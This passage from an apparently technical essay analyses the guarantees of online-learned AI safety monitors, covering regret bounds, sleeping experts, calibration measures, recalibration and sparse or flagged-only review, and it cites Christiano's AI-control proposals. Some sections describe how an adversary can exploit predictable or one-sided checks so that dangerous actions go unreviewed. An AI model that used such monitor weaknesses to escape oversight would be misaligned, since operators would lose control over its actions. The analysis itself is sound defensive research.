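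These two monitors are equally uninformative. Weighting the loss by 100 encourages a learner to state odds 100 times too high, and dividing the second monitor's odds by 100 gives the first monitor's odds. An operator who blocks actions above a fixed threshold may benefit from the second monitor's higher probabilities, but that monitor is no better than the first at telling dangerous actions from safe ones.

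Weighting also magnifies label noise. If a reviewer clicks "unsafe" by mistake, that label has 100 times the usual influence. If one error is a million times worse than another, weighting it in proportion makes the finite-class regret bound a million times larger. Christiano says that treating catastrophes separately is meant to keep such weights from growing too large.

### A separate bound for each kind of action

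The operator can also require low regret separately on each kind of action, such as deletions or database migrations. The standard method uses sleeping experts, also called specialists, which predict only on their own kind of action and abstain, or sleep, on all others. The learner predicts with a Bayesian mixture of the experts that are awake. Each label shifts credence among the awake experts but doesn't change their total credence or the credence of any sleeping expert.

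The bound for ordinary mixtures therefore also holds for the rounds in which a given expert is awake. With N experts and equal starting credences, the learner's total loss in those rounds exceeds that expert's by at most ln N. Chernov and Vovk derive the same bound as a special case of a more general theorem.

This protection raises the regret bound only modestly. With a million rules and 1,000 kinds of action, there are a billion rule-and-kind pairs, each of which can be an expert. The regret bound on each kind is ln 1,000,000,000, or 20.7 nats, compared with 13.8 for a single overall bound. If some rule judges all deletions correctly, the monitor can make at most four confident errors on deletions at level 0.01, regardless of any surplus from harmless file reads.

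Separate bounds for each kind of action can also expose the monitor that always predicts 0.0001. Suppose all 100 unsafe actions are among 2,000 database migrations. That monitor has a loss of 921 nats on the migrations, while a constant prediction of 5 per cent has a loss of 397. If the learner has 100 constant predictions for each of 1,000 kinds of action, its regret on migrations is at most 11.5 nats, so its loss on them is at most 409. If each migration has a 5 per cent chance of being labelled "unsafe", the learner predicts 1 per cent or less for at most 278 of the 2,000 migrations in expectation. An operator could also send all 2,000 migrations to reviewers, since they make up only 0.2 per cent of all actions.

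The kinds of action must be recognisable before the label arrives, as database migrations are. If the kinds could depend on the label, one expert could predict "unsafe" on exactly the unsafe actions and another could predict "safe" on exactly the safe ones, both without any loss. The learner would then have to keep its total loss below 2 ln 2, or 1.4 nats, on every possible sequence, which no learner can do.

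The bound also gives little protection when the kinds of action are very narrow. For a logistic model with 100 features, the operator can run a separate mixture on each kind of action and treat these mixtures as sleeping experts. With a prior variance of 100 and 1,000 kinds, the bound for a kind with 10,000 actions is about 399 nats, which allows 86 confident errors. For a kind with only 100 actions, the bound is 170 nats, although always answering 0.5 would lose only 69. Lowering the prior variance to 1 reduces the bound to 68, which is barely better. To get a useful bound for rare dangers, the operator therefore has to track a larger group that contains them or use a model class with far fewer parameters.

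Sun and colleagues study a related problem, with examples drawn independently from one distribution and a loss between 0 and 1. In general, with N rules and G groups, the average excess loss on a group of n examples is of order $\sqrt{\ln(NG)/n}$, and they prove that the dependence on G cannot be improved. Under an additional condition on the data, the average falls to order ln(NG)/n. For log loss, sleeping experts achieve this faster rate without the condition, because their total excess loss on a group is at most ln(NG).

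Overlapping groups are also difficult because the best model for one group may do badly on another. The operator could avoid this by training a separate model for every combination of group memberships, but 20 overlapping groups can have over a million combinations, so a million actions would leave about one example for each. Sun and colleagues prove that this approach performs poorly when there are many groups, whereas the error of the sleeping-experts method depends only on the logarithm of the number of groups.

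Operators also don't need to list every danger at the start. *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (2019) points out that they can add new experts later, for example when an outside party suggests one, without weakening the guarantees for other groups. The guarantee for a new group covers only the rounds after operators add it, so it doesn't limit earlier errors involving that danger.

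### Comparing the monitor with modified versions of itself

Christiano proposes a larger comparator class that contains every simple modification of the predictor itself. A person could follow Predict on trivial details and use ordinary human judgment on important decisions. Together they would do much better than Predict alone, so Predict would have high regret against this combination. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, he suggests two versions of the class. One contains all strategies that people could carry out with access to Predict, and the other contains all linear predictors that use Predict's output as an additional feature.

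*Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* (Vovk, 2007) shows that a learner can compete with comparators that depend on the prediction it is about to make. Vovk calls these comparators second-guessing experts, and each one is a function that turns the learner's probability p into another probability. If there are K of them and each function is continuous, the learner can guarantee a regret of at most ln K under log loss, the same bound as for K ordinary models.

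Under log loss, the learner chooses p so that the average of the experts' modified probabilities, weighted by the experts' credences, equals p. Suppose two experts have equal credences. One always outputs 0.001, and the other moves the learner's probability halfway towards 0.1. The learner then chooses 0.034, because the second expert changes this to 0.067, and the average of 0.001 and 0.067 is 0.034. Such a p always exists when each expert's output is a continuous function of p. After the label arrives, the learner updates the credences in the usual way.

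Second-guessing experts can correct overconfidence. Vovk notes that people tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, so a useful second-guessing expert would make those probabilities less extreme. If a monitor competes with such an expert, applying the same correction to the monitor's probabilities would not substantially reduce its log loss.

These experts can also serve the same purpose as sleeping experts. A comparator can repeat the monitor's own prediction on routine actions and follow a fixed rule on deletions. Its losses on routine actions then equal the monitor's, so they cancel in the regret. The regret bound therefore limits how much worse than the rule the monitor can do on deletions, regardless of how well it does on routine actions. With a million such comparators, the bound is 13.8 nats. If one of them makes no errors on deletions, the monitor can make at most three confident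 errors there at level 0.01.

The modifications must be continuous, however. Suppose an expert second-guesses the monitor by saying "unsafe" with certainty when the monitor's probability of "unsafe" is below 0.5, and "safe" with certainty otherwise. If the expert is always right, it loses nothing, while the monitor loses at least 0.69 nats a round. No learner can have low regret against such an expert on every sequence. A rule that raises every probability below 0.01 to 0.05 also has a jump, at 0.01, which the operator would have to replace with a gradual transition.

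*Supermartingales in Prediction with Expert Advice* (2010) relates second-guessing experts to internal regret, the loss a learner could have avoided by replacing one particular action with another every time it chose the first. Researchers usually study internal regret for learners that choose actions at random, and the second-guesser's changes are then a continuous function of the learner's probabilities. Swap regret, which allows a replacement for every stated probability at once, is a formal version of Christiano's class.

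How much Christiano's proposal raises the regret bound depends on which modifications the class includes. Adding the monitor's own output to the 100 features raises the bound from 622 to about 628 nats, assuming that Vovk's result for finitely many experts extends to this class. But a linear predictor with this one extra feature must give the monitor's output the same weight for every action. To cancel that weight only on important decisions, the predictor needs another feature, such as the output multiplied by an indicator of importance. This second feature raises the bound to about 633 nats, and someone must specify in advance which decisions are important.

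The regret bound is larger for the class of human strategies. If the class contains every strategy that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound is 693 nats, which allows 150 confident errors even if one of the strategies never errs. Computing the mixture exactly would also require every strategy's answer in every round, but people cannot carry out all the strategies on a million actions. Christiano calls his proposal "an unsatisfying approach, to say the least".

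The larger class also doesn't rule out a high-stakes error. A limit of three errors on deletions is strong for a learning guarantee, but the first may result in the loss of the only backup. To prevent that, the monitor would have to detect that it hasn't yet learned enough to judge the case and pass it to a human.

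## Does low log-loss regret make the stated probabilities reliable?

An operator might use a monitor's stated probabilities to decide which actions a human should review, letting through those with a 1 per cent probability of being unsafe and sending anything riskier to a reviewer. This policy makes sense only if about 1 per cent of the actions given that probability are unsafe. Statisticians call this agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies calibration.

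The standard measure of its failure is the calibration error that Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) study in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*. For each probability p that the monitor states, let n(p) be the number of rounds in which it states p, and m(p) the number of those rounds with label 1. The error after T rounds is

$$\mathrm{CalErr}_T=\sum_p \big|\,m(p)-p\,n(p)\,\big|.$$

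Suppose the monitor gives 900,000 actions a 0.01 probability of being unsafe and 100,000 actions a probability of 0.2. The expected number of unsafe actions is then 9,000 in the first group and 20,000 in the second. If reviewers label 12,600 actions in the first group and 20,000 in the second unsafe, the first group adds 3,600 to the error and the second adds nothing.

Calibration differs from accuracy. Dagan and colleagues describe a place where it rains every day in the first half of a period and never in the second. A forecaster who predicts a 100 per cent chance of rain throughout the first half and 0 per cent throughout the second is perfectly calibrated, but so is one who predicts 50 per cent every day.

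### Labels that always contradict the monitor

Low regret cannot guarantee a small calibration error. Suppose an adversary sees the monitor's probability of "unsafe" before choosing the label, and picks "unsafe" when that probability is 0.5 or less and "safe" when it is higher. Actions given a probability of 0.3 then all turn out unsafe, and actions given 0.7 all turn out safe. Every round adds at least 0.5 to the calibration error, so the error is at least 500,000 after a million rounds.

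Oakes and Dawid published this kind of argument in 1985. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) recounts their result that no forecasting algorithm can be calibrated on all sequences if it outputs one definite probability in each round. This applies to gradient descent, Online Newton Step, AIOLI and the exact Bayesian mixture.

The mixture's regret bound of 622 nats still holds on this sequence. The monitor loses at least 693,147 nats in total, so every fixed model in the class loses at least 692,525.

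For a monitor with low regret, however, this failure is milder than a calibration error of 500,000 suggests. A model with all weights at zero always outputs 0.5 and loses exactly 693,147 nats, so the monitor can lose at most 622 nats more than that. On this sequence, each stated probability that differs from 0.5 by δ adds at least 2δ nats to the loss compared with stating 0.5. The monitor's probabilities can therefore differ from 0.5 by only 0.0003 on average. If the features include a constant, the regret bound also implies that between 48.2 and 51.8 per cent of the labels are "unsafe", so the monitor's probabilities are about right. The calibration error is still large because it is computed separately for each stated probability, even for values as close as 0.4999 and 0.5001. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) similarly observes that, in Oakes's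 example, any small window around 0.5 may contain about as many predictions below 0.5 as above it, in which case the average label in the window is close to one half.

A forecaster can also stay calibrated against the adversary by randomizing. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) describes a protocol in which the adversary sees the distribution from which the forecaster will draw its probability, but not the draw, before choosing the label. If the forecaster picks at random between 0.49 and 0.51, the adversary can't choose the label based on which number was drawn. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that randomized forecasters can achieve calibration on every sequence. For a safety monitor, this requires that reviewers choose labels without seeing the stated probability.

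### Miscalibration without an adversary

A poor fit between the model class and the labels is a more common cause of miscalibration, and pooling nearby probabilities does not hide it. Suppose a monitor judges actions using a constant and one risk feature, which is −1 for file reads, 0 for server restarts and 1 for deletions, all equally frequent. Reviewers label 10 per cent of reads, 10 per cent of restarts and 70 per cent of deletions as unsafe.

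No logistic function of this feature takes those three values. The logistic model with the lowest log loss gives probabilities of about 4, 22 and 64 per cent, and its weights are well within the limit B = 10. A monitor that adopts this model has almost no regret, yet it understates the risk of file reads by more than half. Its calibration error over a million rounds is about 78,000. Gupta and Ramdas (2023) make the general point in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* that a regret bound is relative to the best model in the class, which may itself be miscalibrated even if the data are independent draws from one distribution.

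### Calibration measured in nats

Luo, Senapati and Sharan (2025), in *Simultaneous Swap Regret Minimization via KL-Calibration*, measure calibration on the same scale as log loss. Let $\rho_p$ be the observed frequency of label 1 among the n(p) rounds with stated probability p. Their measure is

$$\mathrm{KLCal}=\sum_p n(p)\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_p\|p),$$

where KL is the same divergence as in the bound for noisy labels. This measure equals the swap regret under log loss, which is the loss that one fixed rule for replacing stated probabilities could have saved. To see why, take the n rounds in which the monitor stated p. Their total loss is

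$$n\Big(\rho\ln\frac1p+(1-\rho)\ln\frac1{1-p}\Big)=n\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|p)+n\Big(\rho\ln\frac1\rho+(1-\rho)\ln\frac1{1-\rho}\Big).$$

The last term doesn't depend on p. The best replacement for p is therefore ρ itself, and it saves exactly n KL(ρ‖p).

Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, use "refinement" for the remaining term, the loss that persists even when the monitor's probabilities are calibrated, because it gave the same probability to safe and unsafe actions. Foster and Hart prove that total loss splits into calibration and refinement for every proper scoring rule, meaning a loss that a forecaster minimizes in expectation by stating the true probability.

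Ordinary regret is enough to bound miscalibration when the labels follow a fixed rule with a margin or are well specified. Refinement is never negative, so KLCal is at most the total loss, which equals the comparator's loss plus regret. With fixed-rule labels and a margin of 0.01, the mixture's total loss, and therefore its KLCal, is at most 529 nats. With well-specified labels, the expected sum of the divergences between true and stated probabilities is at most the regret. KL divergence is convex, so the divergence between a group's average true probability and its average stated probability is at most the group's average divergence. The 622-nat bound therefore limits the whole monitor's miscalibration in expectation, apart from chance variation in the labels. An operator who can't assume either kind of label needs an algorithm that controls swap regret directly.

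### What a bound says about confident verdicts

Suppose KLCal is at most K nats. Each term in the sum is nonnegative, so any group of n actions with stated probability ε and observed frequency ρ satisfies

$$n\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\varepsilon)\le K.$$

For example, suppose K is 600 and the monitor gives each of 900,000 actions a 0.01 probability of being unsafe. Then KL(ρ‖0.01) is at most 0.00067, which holds only if ρ, the share of these actions that are unsafe, is below about 1.4 per cent. If K were ten times larger, the share would still be below 2.4 per cent. In smaller groups, the same K allows much larger errors.

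| Number of actions given a probability of 1% | Largest share that can be unsafe |
|---|---|
| 900,000 | 1.4% |
| 100,000 | 2.3% |
| 10,000 | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 25% |
| 130 | 100% |

The bound therefore supports the monitor's routine verdicts much better than its unusual ones. It also does not make confident errors rare. If 1.4 per cent of 900,000 actions are unsafe, the monitor makes about 12,500 confident errors at level 0.01, whereas it would make 9,000 if its probabilities were exactly right.

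KL divergence is well suited to small probabilities. Luo and colleagues note that it is at least the squared difference between ρ and p, so a bound on KLCal also bounds the total squared error. But a total squared error of 600 would allow 3.6 per cent of the 900,000 actions to be unsafe. A standard calibration error of 10,000 would allow 2.1 per cent, and it would not usefully limit the number of unsafe actions in a group of 10,000.

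An operator's costs determine how much such a gap matters. Suppose a review costs 1 euro and a missed unsafe action costs 80, so reviewing is worthwhile if the risk exceeds 1.25 per cent. An operator who trusts a stated 1 per cent skips the review. If the true share is 1.4 per cent, each skipped review costs 1.12 euros in expected damage, 0.12 more than the review. Foster and Hart prove that calibration is equivalent to having no regret of this kind on average in the long run, for all bounded utility functions at once. Their bound on this regret is proportional to the largest difference a decision can make, so it is weak where one error can destroy the only backup.

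### How to keep swap regret low

Luo and colleagues prove that some randomized forecaster keeps expected KLCal to order $T^{1/3}(\ln T)^{5/3}$. They first consider a forecaster that knows the adversary's probability for the next label before predicting and rounds it to the nearest value on a grid. A finer grid reduces the rounding error but leaves fewer rounds at each value, so the observed frequencies are noisier. About $T^{1/3}$ grid values balance these two sources of error, up to logarithmic factors. The minimax theorem from game theory then implies that a forecaster without advance knowledge can match this performance, but the theorem does not provide a practical procedure for doing so.

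An explicit algorithm exists for a slightly weaker measure, pseudo KL-calibration, which uses the forecaster's probabilities of stating each value rather than the values it actually draws. The algorithm runs one learner for each grid value. Each learner covers the rounds in which the forecaster states its value, and recommends what to state instead. In every round, the algorithm finds a distribution over grid values that stays the same when each value is replaced as its learner recommends, and draws its prediction from that distribution. Apart from rounding error, no rule for replacing stated values can then reduce the loss by more than the learners' combined regret.

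The resulting error is of order $T^{1/3}(\ln T)^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, this expression is about 576, close to the assumed K of 600, but it omits the constants. With Luo and colleagues' grid, the learners' regret totals about 590 nats, and one of the proof's two allowances for rounding adds another 3,300. The grid is finer near 0 and 1, where log loss is most sensitive, but its lowest value is about 0.00036, so the forecaster can never give an action a lower probability of being unsafe.

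Finding an explicit algorithm with a high-probability guarantee for swap regret under log loss is still an open problem. The existing forecaster is also limited as a monitor because it uses only past predictions and labels, not the action it is evaluating.

### The best worst-case rates

The classical rate for standard calibration error comes from a similar trade-off. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) explains it for a forecaster that restricts itself to m grid values. Rounding to the grid adds an error of order T/m, and the errors that remain across the m values add a term of order √(mT). With a million rounds and 100 grid values, both terms are 10,000, or one percentage point per round. Choosing m to balance the two terms gives a total of order $T^{2/3}$, the rate that Foster and Vohra established. KL-calibration has a lower exponent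 because small gaps enter it roughly as squares, so rounding adds less error.

Dagan and colleagues were the first to improve the exponent 2/3 in more than two decades. They did so by studying a variant of a game that Qiao and Valiant had invented. It is played on a row of cells, each of which stands for a small range of probabilities. A plus sign in a cell records that label 1 occurred more often than the forecaster stated there, and a minus sign records that it occurred less often. In each round, one player points to an empty cell. The other player puts a plus or a minus in it, and may erase any minus to the left of that cell and any plus to the right.

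Erasing a sign represents correcting an earlier error. Suppose the forecaster has stated 30 per cent too often for actions that were riskier than that, which leaves a plus sign at 30 per cent. If the next action has a risk of 20 per cent, stating 30 per cent again brings the average risk of the actions given that forecast back towards 30 per cent. Signs left at the end represent errors that the forecaster had no chance to correct.

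With n cells and n rounds, at most n signs can survive. Dagan and colleagues found a strategy that leaves at most order $n^{1-\epsilon}$ signs, for some positive ε that they don't specify. It splits the row into halves and applies itself to each. If a move in the right half erases many minus signs in the left half, the strategy can then favour minus signs, which reduces the number of plus signs. In forecasting, this gives a calibration error of order $T^{2/3-\epsilon/18}$.

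Their proof again shows only that such a forecaster exists. Zhang's version, from July 2026, runs in polynomial time, taking on the order of $T^{7/2}\log T$ steps. For a million rounds, that is around 10²² steps, ignoring constants. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, October 2026) gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, 0.662942288. Dai and Fishelson simplified the strategy for the game from four phases to two and used fewer copies of the game in the translation. For a million rounds, their exponent lowers the figure from 10,000 to about 9,500, again ignoring constants, so the advance matters much more for theory than for any operator.

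Dagan and colleagues also proved the best known lower bound. An adversary can force any forecaster into an error of order $T^{0.54389}$, or about 1,800 for a million rounds. Independent coin tosses already force an error of order √T, because chance alone makes the observed frequencies deviate from the stated probabilities. The stronger bound needs a carefully designed distribution of labels, but the adversary can choose it without seeing any of the forecaster's predictions. The true exponent lies between 0.544 and 0.663.

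### Treating nearby probabilities alike

Part of the difficulty comes from how calibration error is defined, as the example of the adversary who always contradicts the monitor showed. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, illustrate this using a sequence with equally many zeros and ones. A forecaster who always predicts 0.5 has no calibration error on this sequence. If each prediction instead differs from 0.5 by a different tiny amount, each is in its own group with only one label, and the error rises to order T. A monitor that computes its probabilities to many decimal places has the same problem unless the operator groups similar values.

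Smooth calibration error avoids the jump. It is

$$\mathrm{smCE}=\sup_f\sum_{t=1}^T f(p_t)\,(y_t-p_t),$$

where f ranges over all functions with values between −1 and 1 that change by no more than their argument does. Such a function can pick out predictions around 0.01 from those around 0.5, but it must treat 0.0100 and 0.0101 almost alike.

Calibration distance is the smallest total change to the stated probabilities that would make them perfectly calibrated. The best achievable worst-case distance over T rounds grows as √T, and the upper and lower bounds match up to constants. Ji and Gu recount that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found a deterministic forecaster whose calibration distance is at most 2√T + 1 on every sequence, so randomization is no longer necessary. Over a million rounds, this limit is 2,001, or an average of 0.2 percentage points per round.

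When labels are coin tosses, a forecaster can offset past bad luck by stating probabilities slightly above or below 0.5. Qiao and Zheng showed that the smooth error can then stay far below √T, so coin tosses do not prove the lower bound here. Ji and Gu prove it with an adversary that keeps a running total of the differences between labels and stated probabilities. When the total is positive, the adversary makes label 1 more likely, so a forecaster trying to reduce the total has to state probabilities further from 0.5, and a smooth function can detect the resulting errors. Over a million rounds, for example, a total of 100 raises the probability of label 1 from 0.5 to 0.575. If the total ever reaches 333 in either direction, the adversary repeats one label for the rest of the run, and the forecaster can no longer reduce it. Every forecaster therefore has an expected smooth error of at least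 9√T/155, or about 58 for a million rounds.

Smooth calibration suits an operator whose response changes gradually with the stated probability, for example one who reviews a larger share of riskier actions. It suits a fixed blocking threshold less well, because errors on either side of the threshold can offset each other. There may be more unsafe actions than predicted just below the threshold and more safe ones than predicted just above it, yet the operator allows the first group and blocks the second.

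### Recalibrating a live monitor

Gupta and Ramdas combine calibration with a model that looks at its inputs. Their starting point is Platt scaling, a standard way to correct a trained classifier's probabilities. It replaces each probability p with

$$\sigma\big(a\ln\tfrac{p}{1-p}+b\big).$$

A value of a between 0 and 1 makes an overconfident classifier more cautious, and b corrects probabilities that are generally too low or too high. Developers usually fit a and b once, on data held back from training. Online Platt scaling updates them after every label. Since this is logistic regression with two weights, the regret bounds for online logistic regression apply with d = 2, regardless of the underlying monitor's size.

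In one of their simulations, the chance of label 1 alternates between 10 and 90 per cent as the input increases, and the inputs slowly drift away from the training range. At an intermediate stage, no choice of a and b would help much, and online Platt scaling moves the probabilities closer to 50 per cent. Eventually the original classifier predicts the opposite of what happens, and online Platt scaling learns a negative value of a, which reverses the predictions.

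The formal guarantee is weaker than the experiments suggest. The theorem assumes that the classifier's probabilities lie between 0.01 and 0.99, which excludes a monitor's most confident judgments. Gupta and Ramdas ran their experiments with Online Newton Step and allowed weights up to length $B = 100$, which makes the factor $e^B$ in the bound so large that the bound is uninformative. They expect the weights to stay small in practice, as happened in all their experiments.

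Platt scaling also can't repair the monitor that stated 4, 22 and 64 per cent for reads, restarts and deletions. It produces another logistic function of the same risk feature, and the monitor already uses the best one. For such cases, Gupta and Ramdas add calibeating, a method introduced by Foster and Hart, though Kuleshov and Ermon had used its central idea before them. The method sorts the monitor's predictions into bins, such as 0 to 10 per cent, and ignores their exact values. The simplest version, called tracking, replaces each new prediction with the share of past actions in its bin that turned out unsafe. After enough labels, the monitor in the example states about 10, 10 and 70 per cent, which are the correct probabilities.

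In tests on four public datasets, with and without drift, tracking on top of online Platt scaling usually had the lowest calibration error. It has no calibration guarantee, however, since it is deterministic. A second version runs a separate randomized forecaster in each bin and does have one. With bins of width w, the expected error per round is at most

$$\frac w2+\frac{2}{w\sqrt T}.$$

For a million rounds and bins of width 0.1, as in the experiments, this guarantee is 7 percentage points. The best bin width lowers it only to 6.3 points. A guarantee of that size is almost useless for checking an action's stated risk of 1 per cent.

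Wide bins can make a good monitor useless for rare dangers. In the earlier example, all 100 dangers in a million actions are among 2,000 database migrations. A monitor correctly gives migrations a probability of 5 per cent and everything else nearly zero. With bins of width 0.1, all these predictions fall into the lowest bin, and tracking soon replaces them all with about 0.01 per cent. The recalibrated monitor no longer distinguishes migrations from other actions.

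Gupta and Ramdas's theorem about what tracking preserves does not rule this out. They measure sharpness, the ability to separate likely from unlikely cases, by averaging the squared frequency of label 1 in each prediction's bin, and they prove that tracking lowers it by little more than the bin width. But if only one action in 10,000 is unsafe, sharpness can never exceed 0.0001, so a bound that permits a loss of 0.1 would allow tracking to remove all of it. An operator who wants to recalibrate a monitor for rare dangers needs much narrower bins near zero, like those in Luo and colleagues' grid.

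Foster and Hart show that calibration under squared loss carries over to every bounded proper scoring rule, but calibeating does not, because a forecaster can match another's refinement under squared loss and still separate cases less well under a different rule. Their stronger procedure avoids this by calibrating within every combination of the old and new forecasters' bins. Their general results exclude log loss because it is unbounded, though they mention that a modified version of the simple procedure works for it.

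### Calibration within groups

The monitor that missed all 100 dangers by giving every action a probability of 0.0001 is perfectly calibrated, because calibration error does not depend on the inputs. Its entire loss of 1,021 nats is refinement loss, so giving all actions a different shared probability cannot reduce it.

A partial remedy is multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018 as a criterion for algorithmic fairness. It requires the stated probabilities to match the observed frequencies overall and within each of many possibly overlapping groups. For a safety monitor, the groups could be kinds of action, users or tools. The constant monitor fails this test on database migrations, because it gives each one a 0.01 per cent probability of being unsafe, when 5 per cent of them are.

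The size of the group determines whether a worst-case guarantee can exclude such a failure. Suppose an operator runs a separate calibrated forecaster on the 2,000 migrations. A standard calibration guarantee of order $T^{2/3}$ then allows an error of about 159, so it would permit the forecaster to miss all 100 dangers, which adds only 100. Under KL-calibration, the same failure adds 524 nats, more than ten times the rate $T^{1/3}(\ln T)^{2/3}$, which is about 49 for 2,000 rounds. The constants in the proof could still raise the bound above 524, but KL-calibration is far more sensitive to rare dangers than the standard measure.

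Multicalibration, like sleeping experts, needs groups that the operator can recognise before the label arrives. Within a group, it does not require the monitor to distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones, just as ordinary calibration does not. If the 100 dangerous migrations share a feature that defines none of the groups, a monitor can satisfy the requirement by assigning all 2,000 migrations a 5 per cent probability of being unsafe. The operator would at least know to review migrations. However, finding out that 5 per cent are unsafe requires labels for actions that the monitor rated almost certainly safe, which are the ones a busy operator is least likely to check.

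## What if most judgments are never checked, or are checked late?

The bounds so far assume that the monitor receives a correct label after every judgment. At one minute per review, a million labels would take about 16,700 hours, or ten people working full-time for a year. Most operators will check fewer actions than that, and some labels will arrive late or be wrong.

### Random checks

Suppose the operator sends each action to a reviewer independently with probability a, and the monitor updates only on the reviewed actions. A regret bound holds for any sequence of labelled rounds, so the running example's limit of 135 confident errors at level 0.01 applies to the reviewed actions.

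To extend the limit to all actions, let $e_t$ be 1 if the monitor makes a confident error in round t, whether or not anyone notices, and 0 otherwise. Let $c_t$ be 1 if the coin selects round t for review. The monitor states its probability before the toss, and the correct label doesn't depend on the toss, so $c_t$ is independent of $e_t$. Therefore

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T c_t e_t\Big]=\sum_{t=1}^T \mathbb E[c_t]\,\mathbb E[e_t]=a\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T e_t\Big].$$

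The left-hand side is the expected number of errors that reviewers catch, which is at most 135. The expected total number of errors is therefore at most 135/a, or 13,500 if reviewers check 1 per cent of actions. Christiano made the same point in the exchange about unused regret, where he said that evaluating a random fraction x of decisions gives the same kind of bound, with 1/x times as much regret.

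In the earlier example with 135 unfamiliar kinds of dangerous action, the extra errors are repeats. When every label is available, the monitor misjudges each kind once. When each action has a 1 per cent chance of being checked, the monitor repeats the error until an action of that kind is checked, which takes 100 appearances on average.

A single run can be worse than the average, but its total stays below about 17,500 with probability 99.9 per cent. Using the number of labels the monitor actually receives lowers the limit on the expected total. For 10,000 labels, the mixture's regret bound is 392 nats rather than 622, and the limit falls from 13,500 to about 8,500.

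Neither figure helps if only 100 of the million actions are unsafe. Reviewers who check 1 per cent of actions would see one unsafe action on average, and would have a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. Even if one of a million rules is always right, the bound rises from three confident errors with full labels to 300 with 1 per cent checks, which is more than the number of unsafe actions.

The operator can do better by varying the review rate, for example by reviewing all 2,000 database migrations but only 1 per cent of file reads. With sleeping experts, the limit of four confident errors still applies to migrations, while the limit for file reads rises to 400.

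In *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004) proved that average regret can still fall to zero when a forecaster sees only the labels it requests, as long as the number of requests grows slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. A low average is less reassuring when dangers are rare. With 100 randomly chosen labels in a million rounds, the limit on confident errors rises from three to 30,000, which is still only 3 per cent of all judgments.

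### Checks only on flagged cases

Reviewing some actions at random is useful because, if reviewers see only the actions the monitor flags as suspicious, nobody corrects a confident verdict of "safe". Suppose the monitor initially gives migrations a 0.01 probability of being unsafe, but all of them are unsafe. Nobody reviews a migration, so the probability stays at 0.01, and only the number of rounds limits the number of errors. If half of a million actions are migrations, the monitor makes 500,000 confident errors, and its regret on the labelled actions can still be zero.

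Learning theorists call this problem apple tasting, because a taster finds out whether an apple is rotten only by biting into it. For a monitor, flagging an action corresponds to biting the apple. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long introduced the problem. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a fixed rule determines the labels, the lowest worst-case number of mistakes is constant, of order √T or of order T, depending on the class of rules. When the learner sees every label, the √T case doesn't occur.

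Every finite class falls into the constant case. The monitor can flag an action whenever at least one surviving rule classifies it as unsafe. It then never misses an unsafe action, and each false alarm eliminates at least one rule. With a million rules, there can be as many as 999,999 false alarms, so a constant bound is not very reassuring.

The √T case includes a simple class in which exactly one of infinitely many possible actions is unsafe. A monitor that sees every label can call everything safe until the first "unsafe" label arrives, so it makes only one mistake. If it sees labels only for the actions it flags, it must risk either false alarms or repeated misses. Raman and colleagues prove that in this second setting, every learner makes at least √T/8 mistakes in expectation on some sequence, which is at least 125 in a million rounds.

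Helmbold and colleagues found a general remedy, which is to check some "safe" verdicts at random. Take a learner that, with full labels, misses at most $M_-$ dangers and raises at most $M_+$ false alarms. Let it also send each action it considers safe to a reviewer with probability q. Reviewers catch each miss with probability q, so the expected number of misses is at most $M_-/q$. The expected number of unnecessary checks is at most qT. Choosing $q=\sqrt{M_-/T}$ makes these two limits equal, and the expected number of mistakes, counting unnecessary checks, is at most

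$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}.$$

For the halving predictor with a million rules, which makes at most 19 mistakes of either kind, this comes to about 8,700.

The formula treats an unnecessary check as being as bad as a missed danger. Suppose a miss is as bad as 100 unnecessary checks, and the limit with full labels is 135 confident errors. The best q is then √(100 × 135/1,000,000), or 11.6 per cent, which gives about 116,000 extra checks and at most 1,160 missed dangers at level 0.01 in expectation. If a miss and an unnecessary check were equally bad, both numbers would be about 11,600.

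Raman and colleagues also cover the case where no rule predicts every label correctly. Their algorithm flags every action with at least a small probability and divides each observed loss by the probability of observing it, which makes its loss estimates right on average. With a million rules and a million rounds, the minimum flagging probability is 0.26 per cent, and the expected number of mistakes is at most about 11,150 more than the best rule makes.

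The checks should be unpredictable. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) shows that a learner without randomness can still succeed, but may make more mistakes when labels are imperfect. If the best rule makes k mistakes over T rounds, a deterministic learner may make on the order of √(kT), compared with k + √T for a randomized one. With k = 1,000 and a million rounds, that is about 31,600 mistakes compared with 2,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

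An adversary can exploit predictable checks because it can compute in advance which actions a deterministic monitor will flag. It divides the million rounds into 31 phases of about 32,000 rounds, and in each phase a different rule classifies every action as unsafe while all the others classify it as safe. The adversary makes every flagged action safe. If the monitor flags more than 1,000 actions in every phase, it raises more than 31,000 false alarms. If it flags 1,000 or fewer in some phase, the adversary makes all the other actions in that phase unsafe. The monitor then misses about 31,000 dangers, while that phase's rule makes at most 1,000 mistakes.

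An operator who reviews a log after the fact can choose the order in which the monitor judges the actions. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, show that choosing the order slows the growth in mistakes for some classes, but not for the class with a single unsafe action. There, the number of mistakes still grows as the square root of the number of actions, up to logarithmic factors.

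#### Logistic monitors

*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) studies logistic and related models under the same kind of feedback. It proves that a greedy learner, which keeps refitting its model to the labels it gets, may never correct a false negative. In the paper's construction, one type of input makes up a tenth of the data and shares no features with the rest, and its true value is just above the cutoff for flagging. Noise in the first few labels can push the estimate below the cutoff, after which the learner gets no more labels for that type.

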